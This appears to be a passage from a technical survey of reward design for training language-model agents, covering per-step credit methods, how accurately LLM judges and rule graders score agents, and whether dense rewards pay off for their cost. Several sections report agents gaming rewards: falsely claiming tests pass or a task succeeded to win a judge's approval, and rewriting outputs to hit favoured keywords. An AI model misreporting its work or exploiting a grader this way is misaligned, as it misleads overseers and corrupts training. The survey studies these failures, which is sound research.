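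DeepSeek-AI merges more than ten specialist models into DeepSeek-V4 by training the final model to match their probabilities on its own attempts. Other developers do this by using the log-ratio of the specialist's probability to the final model's probability for each sampled token as that token's advantage. DeepSeek-AI found that this makes the updates noisy and often unstable, so it compares the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary. The specialists had already learned from their own rewards, so this method transfers their skills to the final model but does not teach it to solve a task that all of them fail.

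### Training the second model alongside the agent

PRIME, which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a second language model on outcomes while the policy learns. It rewards each token by the log-ratio of the token's probability under the second model to its probability under a reference model. Liu, Wang and colleagues adapted the idea to agents in iStar, which rewards whole steps.

In iStar, the policy makes eight attempts at a task, and the program pairs successful attempts with failed ones. The second model, $\pi_\phi$, usually starts as a copy of the base policy and learns to minimise

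$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(\tau^+)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau^+)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(\tau^-)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau^-)}\right)$$

Here $\tau^+$ is the successful attempt, $\tau^-$ the failed one, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the policy that made them, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Lowering this loss makes the actions of successful attempts more probable under $\pi_\phi$ and those of failed attempts less so. The reward for a step is then

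$$r_t = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The experiments use β = 0.05, so an action gets a reward of about +0.035 if the second model assigns it twice the probability that the policy does, and about −0.035 if the second model assigns it half the probability. The algorithm normalises these rewards over all steps in the group, which scales them up to full-sized advantages, and adds them to the advantage from the outcome.

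Averaged over three runs with 7-billion-parameter models, the success rates were:

| Method | WebShop | Visual Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO (outcomes only) | 77.4% | 86.3% |
| GRPO (outcomes only) | 80.1% | 85.6% |
| PRIME | 81.5% | not applicable |
| GiGPO | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5% | 91.7% |

RLOO is a close relative of GRPO that compares each attempt with the average of the others. The Sokoban result is more convincing than the WebShop one, because iStar's lead on Sokoban is well outside the variation between runs, while its lead over GiGPO on WebShop is not. In a single-run test on WebShop, rewarding tokens instead of steps lowered success from 89.1% to 82.0%, which fits DeepSeek-AI's complaint about noise. Adding the step rewards to the outcome reward before normalising lowered success to 81.3%.

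Liu, Wang and colleagues also trained agents for conversations in which each side has a private goal and GPT-4o scores how well the agent achieves its own. They report improvements of up to 14% and 48% over ordinary reinforcement learning, but the scores rose from 7.92 to 8.06 and from 6.68 to 7.16 on a scale of 0 to 10, or about 2% and 7%.

Comparing the two papers' baselines requires more caution. Both papers give a WebShop success rate for the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO. Tan and colleagues quote 66.1% from earlier work, while Liu, Wang and colleagues report 80.1% from their own runs. This 14-point difference, from settings or evaluation alone, is larger than the gain over GRPO that either team reports on this benchmark. Liu, Wang and colleagues also report the best score each method reached on validation tasks, which inflates the results for every method in the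 table.

In an earlier version of the paper, *Online Process Reward Leanning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argued that the step rewards are a form of potential-based shaping and therefore leave the best policy unchanged. Their proof concerns the sum of the rewards over an attempt, but iStar normalises each step's reward and credits it separately. The sum also contains a leftover term that disappears only if the fixed reference model equals the current policy, which stops being true once the policy learns. The main text of the published version makes only the weaker claim that the loss corresponds to learning a reward for each step.

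### Reading the agent's internal state

A language model's internal activations may also carry information about whether its current step is right. In *PAIR*, Kim, In and colleagues (2026) train small classifiers, called probes, to detect this information, and use the probes' output as the reward for each step. The agent computes the activations anyway, so scoring the steps takes almost no extra computation.

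Their most useful finding is that a probe on the hidden states, the vectors a model computes for each token, learns whether a step fits with the steps before it, even when those steps are mistaken. If the repair agent has wrongly decided that the bug lies in the chunk size, another edit to the chunk size fits better than going back to the shared function. On test cases built this way, the hidden-state probes performed at chance or worse. Using one of them as a reward lowered the success rate on GTA, a tool-use benchmark, from 18.5% with outcomes alone to 13.7%.

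Attention, the weight the model gives to different parts of the earlier text, was more reliable than the hidden-state score when earlier steps were wrong. PAIR therefore uses a second probe that takes both as input. The reward depends on how a step's score compares with the attempt's running average.

| Reward | GTA | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 18.5% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini judging each step | 23.9% | 42.0% |
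| PAIR | 24.9% | 45.0% |

On GTA, PAIR's one-point lead over the prompted judge is well within the variation between runs. Using the probe's score without the running average gave 23.0% and 41.5%, slightly below the prompted judge. PAIR's main advantage is that it needs no calls to another model. Its probes are trained once, before the agent's training starts, but the network they read keeps changing as the agent learns, so their scores could become less accurate over a long run.

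### What is missing when no attempt succeeds

Some of these methods still train a judge. Liu, Wang and colleagues call iStar's second model an implicit process reward model, and PRIME has one too. Both methods get their labels from outcomes but use the learned model to assign credit to each step. The PAIR paper says the method needs no separate reward model, but its probes learn from steps labelled correct or incorrect, as a process reward model does. HCAPO trains no extra model but relies on the policy's assessment of its own actions, with the true outcome as a check. Only GiGPO bases step credit entirely on what happened.

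| Method | Trains a judge? | If every attempt in a group fails |
|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | No | All step advantages are zero |
| HCAPO | No, the policy rates its own steps | All step advantages are zero |
| PRIME and iStar | Yes, on outcomes | Scores reflect successes on earlier tasks |
| Progress advantage | No, it compares two existing models | Scores reflect earlier training |
| PAIR | Yes, on labelled steps | Scores reflect the labelled examples |

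When every attempt at a task earns zero reward, GiGPO has only equal rewards to compare and HCAPO multiplies its ratios by zero, so neither produces an update. iStar still can, because its second model may have learned from other tasks that reproducing a bug tends to precede success. But if the agent has never succeeded at any task, iStar has no pairs to learn from, so its second model remains a copy of the policy and every log-ratio is zero. PAIR's probes can score steps even then, but only because someone has already labelled similar steps.

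None of these methods provides evidence about what would have worked on the task. When every attempt at the Dask repair failed, iStar or PAIR might have favoured reading the shared function over a random edit, but the group had no successful attempt to show that changing the chunk size was not enough. RLVP's penalties would also have produced an update, but only against moves that a rule already forbids. Hou and colleagues got this evidence only by having a stronger model write part of the attempt.

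## How often judges and rules score agents correctly

When every attempt in a group fails, the agent can learn only from the scores of a rule or a judge, so errors in those scores largely determine what it learns. Measures of a judge's accuracy include its false-positive rate, its recall (the share of successful attempts it accepts) and its precision (the share of accepted attempts that succeeded). Precision falls as successes become rarer, even if the judge's recall and false-positive rate stay the same.

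Suppose a repair agent makes 1,000 attempts, 5% succeed, and the judge is again right about 90% of successes and 90% of failures. It accepts 45 of the 50 successes and 95 of the 950 failures. Its precision is 45/140, or about 32%. With a success rate $p$, recall $R$ and false-positive rate $F$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pR}{pR + (1-p)F}$$

Perfect recall would raise the judge's precision only to about 34%. To reach 90%, the judge would have to accept no more than about 0.5% of failures. If half the attempts succeeded, the judge would have a precision of 90% without any change, so a precision figure from a benchmark with many successes can badly mislead a developer whose agent rarely succeeds.

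### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Low precision need not send training in the wrong direction. If the judge's errors are unrelated to what the agent does, the expected score of an action that leads to success with probability $p$ is

$$0.9\,p + 0.1\,(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.8\,p$$

Suppose reproducing the bug first raises the chance of a correct repair from 5% to 10%. The expected score then rises from 0.14 to 0.18, so the better action still earns more on average. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the constant 0.1 and leaves the slope of 0.8, the recall minus the false-positive rate. Learning should favor the better action as long as this slope is positive.

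The errors do make learning slower. The number of attempts it takes to tell two actions apart grows with the variance of the score and shrinks with the square of the difference in expected score. For two actions with similar success rates, this judge compares with a perfect verifier as follows:

| Agent's success rate | Judge's precision | Attempts required, relative to a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|
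| 50% | 90% | 1.6 times |
| 25% | 75% | 1.8 times |
| 5% | 32% | 4 times |
| 0.5% | 4% | 29 times |

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, most of them on mathematics. In one, experimenters flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when they flipped 30%, so random errors can do harm even when correct answers still earn more reward on average (the slope here was 0.4).

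Scoring errors are more dangerous when the agent can choose to trigger them. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct repairs and 10% of failed ones, but accepts 40% of failed repairs that end with a confident claim that all tests pass. An agent that always makes this claim and succeeds 2% of the time has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.98 = 0.41. An agent that never makes the claim and succeeds 5% of the time has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14, so training favours the worse agent.

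Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues that used a checker with a deliberate flaw of this kind, triggered by the word "python". Accuracy on arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, versus 85.6% with a correct checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it, because the trigger gained too little reward.

### Judges and rules on web tasks

In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) measured how often judges score web agents correctly. They collected 1,302 attempts by agents built on four language models. The attempts covered 351 tasks from five benchmarks, involving shopping sites, forums, real websites and office software. Six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning, and recorded whether each attempt succeeded, caused side effects or got stuck repeating actions. Where two experts labelled the same attempts,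 they agreed on success 89.3% of the time, so even a perfect judge could not match every label.

The team then compared 12 judges, and the benchmarks' own rule-based graders, with the experts. Some of the results were:

| Grader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading a text version of the final page | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, seeing the final screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
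| Qwen2.5-VL, reading a text version of the final page | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| NNetNav, an earlier judge that reads summaries of each change | 52.5% | 82.4% |
| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |

No judge reached 70% precision. The rules were more precise but missed 44% of the real successes. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine, and the rule accepted only the exact string "Acadia National Park", so an agent that gave the right answer in a full sentence failed. On WebArena, the GPT-4o agent's success rate was 25.6% according to the rules, 42.3% according to the experts and 50.0% according to the GPT-4o judge. Developers who use outcome-checking rules like these instead of judges can still end up training on wrong rewards.

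Whether the rules or the best judge would make the better reward depends on how often the agent succeeds. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) reports that the four agents succeeded on 17% to 33% of the benchmark's test tasks. If the average is about 25%, the GPT-4o judge accepts roughly 12% of failures and the rules accept roughly 4%. By the same arithmetic as before, the judge would require about 2.2 times as many attempts as a perfect verifier, and the rules about 2.7 times as many. For an agent that succeeds 5% of the time, the judge would require about 5.5 times as many and the rules about 4.5 times as many, so the stricter rules would be the better reward.

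That calculation is valid only if the errors are unrelated, but some of the judges' errors depended on what the agent wrote. In one attempt, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then stated in its reasoning that it had succeeded, and the judge accepted the claim.

Experiments disagree about how much an agent's account of its work sways judges. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that three judges rated the probability of failure 0.27 to 0.36 higher when an agent admitted failure than when it claimed success, whatever the real outcome. But when Li showed three judges the agent's final message along with its software patch, the share of bad patches they accepted changed by −1.5, −0.5 and +0.6 percentage points, all within the noise. Perhaps the agent's account matters less when the judge can read the code.

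### Newer judges

Newer judges have passed 70% precision, but mostly by becoming stricter. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports that judges that write out an answer reach 77–89% precision on AgentRewardBench's attempts, but only 35–65% recall. Kev-4B, a small model that returns a probability, had the best balance, with 65.3% precision and 88.0% recall. Its F1 score of 75.0 is about the same as the GPT-4o judge's 75.9 in 2025, although the judges did not all see the same information.

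Results on other tasks vary, and two 2026 papers disagree about how much the judging method matters. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 attempts at phone tasks with human labels, 53% of them successes. Judges' accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%, depending on the model and the method, and a simple prompt with 48 screenshots did about as well as the more elaborate methods, or better. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a larger effect of method. Its own judge had a Cohen's kappa (agreement with people, corrected for chance) of 0.64, compared with 0.44 and 0.31 for two earlier judges, and giving those judges a newer model closed little of the gap.

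The best result comes from *CUA-Universe* (2026), where a judge filtered training data from 16 applications. Annotators rated 475 of 480 accepted attempts as full successes and the other five as partial successes. They found 25 full successes among 480 rejected attempts. The judge's 99% precision is good enough for nearly any training method, but that figure depends on how often those agents succeeded.

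Judging software repairs is much harder. Li gave three judges the bug reports for 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified and the final patches from 35 coding agents, then compared the judges' verdicts with the hidden test results.

| Judge | Median share of failed patches accepted | Median share of correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% |
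| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% |

At these rates, if an agent repaired 5% of bugs, about 9% of the patches that GPT-6 Sol accepted would be correct. Some of the hidden tests may be wrong. Another model, which saw the maintainers' fix, disputed 23% of the test failures among patches that most judges had accepted. Correcting for these disputes lowered the average false-positive rates by only two to four percentage points. The judges could not run the code, so these figures do not apply to a judge that can.

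### Judges that can check the result

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, measured how much access to the environment helps. Their benchmark has 516 attempts at 155 tasks in web search, files and databases, and office documents. For the files, databases and documents, they replayed the agent's actions to restore the final state and let the judge inspect it with tools. For the search tasks, the judge could look things up on the web. The F1 scores were:

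| Judge | Record only | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.0 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | not tested |

If half the attempts succeeded, a judge that accepted everything would score about 67, so several of these models were of little use without tools. The gain was largest for presentations, where GPT-5 mini rose from 45.1 to 76.3, and smallest for databases, where it rose from 65.5 to 67.3. Letting the judge take more turns helped, but more reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 at low reasoning effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high.

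Shi and colleagues conclude that interactive judges built on weaker models outperform the best judges that only read. That holds for DeepSeek-V3.2 but not for GPT-5 mini, which still scored below Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison between interactive and read-only judges built on the same model is more convincing, and it agrees with Dai and colleagues' results on phones. But an F1 score does not measure the false-positive rate, which matters most when successes are rare.

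### Scoring single steps

Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ToolPRMBench*, tested judges on single actions by agents that call software tools. Each of its 984 test cases contains the history so far, a correct next action and a plausible wrong one, so guessing gives 50%. Some wrong actions are a model's departures from a known good solution. For others, a language model found the first mistake in a failed attempt and wrote a correction. Accuracy on the four sources of tasks was:

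| Judge | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolPRM-GRPO (4 billion parameters, trained for this) | 84.7% | 73.3% | 86.4% | 70.0% | 78.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 91.5% | 93.0% | 45.9% | 70.0% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5 | 87.3% | 82.5% | 44.1% | 83.7% | 74.4% |
| Web-Shepherd | 52.0% | 64.0% | 37.5% | 43.4% | 49.2% |

The trained judge's lead comes entirely from BFCL, one of the two sources that supplied its training data. GPT-5 beat it on the other three sources. The comparison may also favour GPT-5 and Claude, because both helped check the labels. Web-Shepherd, which did well on its own benchmark of web actions, was no better than guessing here.

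GPT-5 was less accurate than random guessing on BFCL. This is hard to explain by random error, and suggests that GPT-5 consistently prefers the wrong kind of action or that the labels are faulty. In one example, the user wants some files copied to a folder. The agent has to change directory first because the copy tool works only inside the current directory, but the wrong action looks more direct. An agent rewarded with GPT-5's scores could learn to skip such preparatory steps. When Li, Yao and colleagues used judges to choose among eight candidates, judges with less than 50% accuracy on the benchmark often made the results worse.

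The tasks differ too much for a fair comparison between the average of about 75% on steps and the 91% on whole phone attempts, even though guessing would give about 50% on both. *iOSWorld* (2026) allows a fairer comparison because people and both kinds of judge graded the same criteria on 128 phone attempts. The judge that read whole attempts wrongly passed 79 criteria, while the one that worked step by step wrongly passed 188. The step-by-step judge gave an average score of 0.83, compared with 0.70 from people.

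A judge evidently has to see the steps of an attempt, even if it gives only one score at the end. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into correct customer-service attempts without changing the final reply. A 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty attempts, but it flagged the correct originals exactly as often because their requests and replies were identical. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it caught every fault of these kinds and flagged none of 100 correct attempts. Natural mistakes are probably harder to spot than these inserted faults.

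### Why a benchmark score is not enough

A judge's measured accuracy can be too high because its developer tuned the prompt on the test cases. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, had a language model rate the quality of code on a five-point scale while another model rewrote its prompt. The judge matched the reference score on 80% of the 15 directories used for tuning, but with the same prompt it matched on 51.9% of the full set of 54. Exact agreement on a five-point scale is a strict test. A model also supplied 39 of the 54 reference scores, so part of the drop may come from those scores.

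Four rounds of rewriting the rubric did not improve agreement on the full set. Having the judge write an explanation before giving a score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, a gain of five more directories.

Wahi's pipeline also included a judge whose errors depended on the agent's behaviour. The judge scored legal explanations and favoured certain keywords, and the optimizer rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation contained them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects. Wahi concludes that a mechanical check should be able to overrule a judge's approval, but a judge's approval should never overrule a mechanical check.

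Two judges can also have the same accuracy and make opposite errors. Wang, Gu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter phone agent with GRPO four times, changing only the source of the reward:

| Source of reward | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Agent's best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld's rules | 98.6% | 87.2% | 94.6% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 86.9% | 93.6% | 92.2% | 45.4% |
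| GPT-5.2 | 93.7% | 75.6% | 88.8% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 80.2% | 93.6% | 88.8% | 39.9% |

Agents trained on more accurate rewards performed better, though the rules had an advantage because AndroidWorld's checker also did the final scoring. GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate judges, but GPT-5.2 marked fewer failures as successes, and the agent trained on its rewards was slightly better. That difference disappeared on the full task set when the team compared the final versions of the agents instead of the best ones. Gupta and Joshi cite firmer evidence from code generation. With a slope of 0.3 in both cases, a model scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

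The accuracy a judge needs to be useful varies. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with 81% accuracy or less made a model worse. But Qi and colleagues' judge, which was right about 80% of the time, helped double a web agent's success rate.

A judge's errors can also change as the agent improves. Among Li's 35 coding agents, judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half on the same issues. These were different agents, not one agent during training, but better agents may well write more convincing failures. If so, a judge tested on the starting policy's attempts will be less reliable by the end of training than the test suggested.

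Some of a judge's apparent errors are errors only if the developer cares about nothing but the final result. On a benchmark of retail customer service, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 71.1% of conversations and GPT-4o in 62.0%, but GPT-6 Sol's verdicts put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead. Claude often called a tool and replied to the customer in the same turn, which the written policy forbids but the benchmark's reward does not penalize. An agent trained on these verdicts would learn to stop doing this.

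For training, the most damaging errors are false acceptances that the agent can cause through its own actions. A benchmark can easily miss them because its attempts come from other agents, which were not rewarded for fooling the judge. In the example of the confident claim, if only 2% of failed attempts contained it, the judge's overall false-positive rate would be 10.6% instead of 10%. Agents can even exploit a more accurate judge more than a less accurate one. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both kinds of error on the policy's own attempts, at the start and end of training, and searching for inputs that fool the judge.

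## Whether denser feedback trains better agents for the same cost

An accurate judge can still be a waste of money if spending the same amount on more attempts would have trained a better agent. Several teams have compared sparse and dense rewards by training the same model with each. Their results vary widely, partly because they measured success and cost differently.

### Partial credit in games and software repair

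Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, varied how often an agent gets a reward in TextWorld, a text game about moving through rooms and handling objects. The game can reward useful steps along the way because it has the solution. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with RLOO, a close relative of GRPO, and with PPO (proximal policy optimization), which trains a second network to predict future reward and uses the predictions to assign credit. Before training, the model won 29% of games.

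| Average steps per reward | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2 (sparse) | 41% | 35% |
| 2.9 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.2 | 58% | 55% |

Denser rewards helped in three of the four comparisons, but PPO learned nothing at the middle density. Wang and Ammanabrolu conclude that developers must match the density to the algorithm. With 100 test games, the difference between two of these rates has a standard error of about 7 points, so luck could explain much of PPO's 12-point drop but is unlikely to explain RLOO's 20-point gain. The choice of algorithm could matter more than the density. On another set of TextWorld games, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 88% with PPO, 51% with RLOO and 18% with GRPO.

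They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on SWE-Gym, a collection of real programming tasks. The untrained model scored 4%. Training with a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise raised the score to 4.2%, while rewarding the share of tests passed raised it to 22%. Training with rewards from two judges gave results in between, 7.2% with CodeRM-8B and 9.3% with GPT-4.1. These judges wrote their own tests for the agent's code, so they were closer to improvised verifiers than to judges that read a transcript.

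This supports the advocates of judges in one respect, since the agent learned more from an imperfect judge than from a correct reward that was nearly always zero. But a developer who already has a test suite would have done much better by counting the tests that pass than by using a learned judge.

The evidence for both lessons is thin, because the evaluation used only 25 tasks. Each task is worth 4 points, so the GPT-4.1 judge's lead over the all-or-nothing reward is little more than one task. The 22% gain is much larger, but it is in the average share of tests passed rather than the share of tasks solved. A repair that passes nine tests out of ten counts as 0.9, and only one of the four agents trained on exactly that measure. The signals that train agents and the tests that evaluate them may share assumptions about what counts as progress, which Chen and colleagues list among the main unsolved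 problems in research on long tasks.

Denser feedback may give no lasting advantage when success means passing every test. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the same two rewards on programming problems that a model answers in a single response. Across three models, one of them trained with both GRPO and RLOO, rewarding the share of tests passed changed the final success rate by +0.3, −0.2, −2.2 and −0.1 points. One model trained with GRPO learned faster at first with this reward, but the lead faded. By the end, its two versions either both solved or both failed 97% of the training problems.

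The reward was denser, since about 47% of attempts in the groups that produced updates got partial credit. Li, Liu and colleagues argue that the share of tests passed is a poor guide to how close a program is to being correct. A brute-force program may pass most tests even though its approach won't lead to a correct solution, while a nearly correct program may fail most of them because of a small bug. Updates from different partial solutions also pull the policy in different directions and tend to cancel out.

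Their models already solved many of the problems, so all-or-nothing rewards gave them plenty to learn from, unlike in SWE-Gym. Partial credit can also reward something too easy. *Agnostics* (2025) gave a reward of 0.2 to programs that ran without an error but printed the wrong output. The models trained this way solved fewer problems than one trained without this credit, and some of their programs just printed "0".

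### When the model rarely succeeds

The most striking result in favour of dense rewards comes from a single mathematics problem. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a competition question about how many pairs of whole numbers satisfy an equation. For the dense reward, a judge gave increasing credit for five intermediate results from the known solution. They also fine-tuned one copy of the model toward the right answer and another away from it.

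| Starting model | Before training | Outcome reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Tuned toward the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Tuned away from the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The dense reward made a very large difference for the unmodified model and almost none for the model that already succeeded a quarter of the time. Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach a model behaviour it almost never shows. But the unmodified model already succeeded in 3.9% of attempts, or about one in 26, and the model that started at zero never produced a right answer with the dense reward. Its average score did climb to about 0.6, so it learned some of the intermediate steps.

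Clay and colleagues trained and tested the model on the same problem, using a judge that knew the steps of the solution, so the experiment does not show that the model got better at solving new problems. A second experiment had less extreme results. A smaller model that initially produced a certain film quotation 0.5% of the time did so 10% of the time after training with an outcome reward, and nearly 50% of the time after training with a reward for similar wording. For a copy of the model that had already practised the quotation, the similarity reward did worse than the outcome reward. Clay and colleagues suggest that the similarity reward gave too little incentive to get the wording exactly right.

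Demonstrations can remove much of the need for dense rewards. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained agents to plan trips that fit a traveller's budget and preferences. Models of three sizes first imitated 1,198 successful attempts by a stronger model, then trained with GRPO. A program scored the finished plan in one of four ways: success only, coarse partial credit, detailed partial credit, or a staged reward that began with detailed credit and ended with success only.

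| Model size | After imitation | Success only | Coarse credit | Detailed credit | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 6.9% | 33.8% | 30.1% | 33.1% | 34.9% |
| 3 billion | 12.2% | 46.6% | 48.2% | 47.0% | 49.9% |
| 7 billion | 19.7% | 60.9% | 58.9% | 62.8% | 57.0% |

The staged reward ranked first for the two smaller models and last for the largest. Wu and colleagues conclude that small models benefit from staged guidance and larger ones do not need it. This is plausible, because smaller models start with fewer successes. If all tasks were equally hard, about 56% of the smallest model's first groups of eight attempts would contain no success, compared with 17% of the largest model's.

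But the differences are small. The staged reward beat the success-only reward by 1.1 points for the smallest model and 3.3 for the mid-sized one, and with 1,000 test trips the standard error is about 2 points. Outcome-only feedback brought every model within 3.3 points of the best result, although Wu and colleagues call it insufficient for long tasks. The choice of tasks mattered far more. With the same staged reward, the mid-sized model reached 49.9% after training on a mixture of easy and hard trips and 25.9% after training on hard trips alone.

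Dense rewards may also make an agent worse at other tasks. After training on detailed credit, the largest model's accuracy on unrelated search questions fell from 41.9% to 36.7%. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to the density of the reward, but the success-only reward also lowered accuracy, to 38.7%, while coarse partial credit raised it slightly, to 42.9%.

### Rewards for each turn of a conversation

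Rewarding each step gives a developer more ways to make mistakes than scoring the finished work. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, trained agents for airline customer service. A program compared each action with a reference solution. It gave 1 for an exact match, 0.3 for looking something up and 0.1 for a change to the database that was not in the solution, with small penalties for errors and repetition. A 30-billion-parameter model succeeded in 58% of test conversations before training, 68% after training on outcomes and 54% after training with these per-turn rewards.

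Looking something up was equally common in successful and failed conversations, so rewarding it taught the agent nothing about how to succeed. The team then measured how strongly each kind of action correlated with success and adjusted the rewards to match, giving 0 for looking something up and a penalty of 0.1 for a change outside the solution. With these rewards and a modified way of computing advantages, the model reached 69.5%.

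The experiment is weaker evidence against dense rewards than the 14-point gap suggests. The team attributes 70% of the gap to a lower learning rate in the run with dense rewards, 25% to spreading the updates over uninformative turns, and only 5% to the cause the abstract emphasises, conflict between the rewards for single turns and the outcome. An earlier run with outcome rewards and ordinary GRPO also ended at 54%, so settings other than density could make just as much difference. Calibrated rewards beat outcome rewards by only three conversations out of 200. For the smaller, 4-billion-parameter model, the team tried several designs before one beat outcome rewards.

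### Equal updates, equal tokens and equal time

Most of these comparisons give each method a similar number of attempts or updates but don't count the tokens used for the extra feedback. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, counted them in 1,668 training runs with small models on mathematics problems. For most of their comparisons, they wrote down their hypotheses before the runs.

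Singh and colleagues get their main dense reward from sampled continuations, like the labels in Math-Shepherd. They cut each solution at five points and have the model finish it four times from each cut. Each segment's credit is the change in the share of continuations that reach the right answer. If the cuts are evenly spaced, one continuation from each cut adds up to 5/6 + 4/6 + 3/6 + 2/6 + 1/6 = 2.5 full solutions. Four from each cut therefore take as many tokens as ten more solutions, or 10/11 of the total, which matches the 91% they measured.

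With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this step reward beat outcome-only GRPO by 1.5 points after the same number of updates. But 12.25 million tokens allowed 584 updates with outcome rewards and only 50 with the step reward, which then trailed by 14.3 points. At equal training time, it trailed by 7.8 points. This gap is smaller because a computer can generate continuations in large batches and does not have to train on them.

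The team also tried cheaper versions. Two of them replaced the continuations with a learned critic, a simple regression that predicts success from the policy's hidden states, much as PAIR's probes score steps. One version credited each segment with the change in predicted success, and the other subtracted the prediction from the final reward as a baseline. The differences from outcome-only GRPO, in percentage points, were:

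| Source of step credit | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −14.3 | −7.8 |
| Two continuations per cut | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| One continuation per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Critic, change in prediction | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Critic, prediction as baseline | +0.7 | −0.7 |

The critics use no extra tokens, but fitting them lengthened training by almost a quarter, which turned a small gain into a small loss.

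These comparisons stop when the faster method has used up its budget, which might be too early for a slow method's benefits to appear. In another test, with longer solutions, the team therefore gave four continuation-based versions as much training time as outcome-only GRPO had needed to use up its tokens. None did better than GRPO. The two closest scored 1.1 points lower, and for the one with a single continuation per cut, the gap could be due to chance.

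Choosing problems by difficulty was a more effective use of compute. Before each update, the program predicted the model's chance of solving each of 24 candidate problems and trained mostly on those nearest 50%. With the same number of tokens, this raised accuracy by 1.7 points for one model and 0.8 for another, but four other models showed no clear gain. It tended to help when the candidates were hard for the model, so selection shifted training toward easier ones. Outcome-only GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of the same results. A dense reward that beats an untuned baseline by a point or two may therefore be no better than a different learning rate.

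### What an agent's attempt costs

Suppose outcome rewards need $N_{\text{sparse}}$ attempts to reach some success rate and dense rewards need $N_{\text{dense}}$. If scoring an attempt costs $c$ times as much as making it and training on it, the dense reward saves money when

$$\frac{N_{\text{sparse}}}{N_{\text{dense}}} > 1 + c$$

With four continuations per cut, $c$ is about 10 when measured in tokens. It is nearly 3 when measured in time, because an update with the step reward took almost four times as long. Singh and colleagues estimated that these updates were only 1.56 times as efficient as those of outcome-only GRPO, and their test tended to overestimate the benefits. The step reward is therefore very unlikely to have made up for the extra tokens or time it required.

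An agent's attempt takes longer than a mathematics solution because the agent also has to wait for programs to run and pages to load. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *Tev*, built 1,170 long computing tasks, on which an attempt by Gemini 3.6 Flash took a median of 12.4 minutes. If a judge took 30 seconds to read such an attempt, $c$ would be about 0.04, and the judge would make up for the time it added by cutting the number of attempts by 4%. If it judged 84 steps one after another at 5 seconds each, $c$ would be nearly 0.6, and it would have to cut the number of attempts by more than a third.

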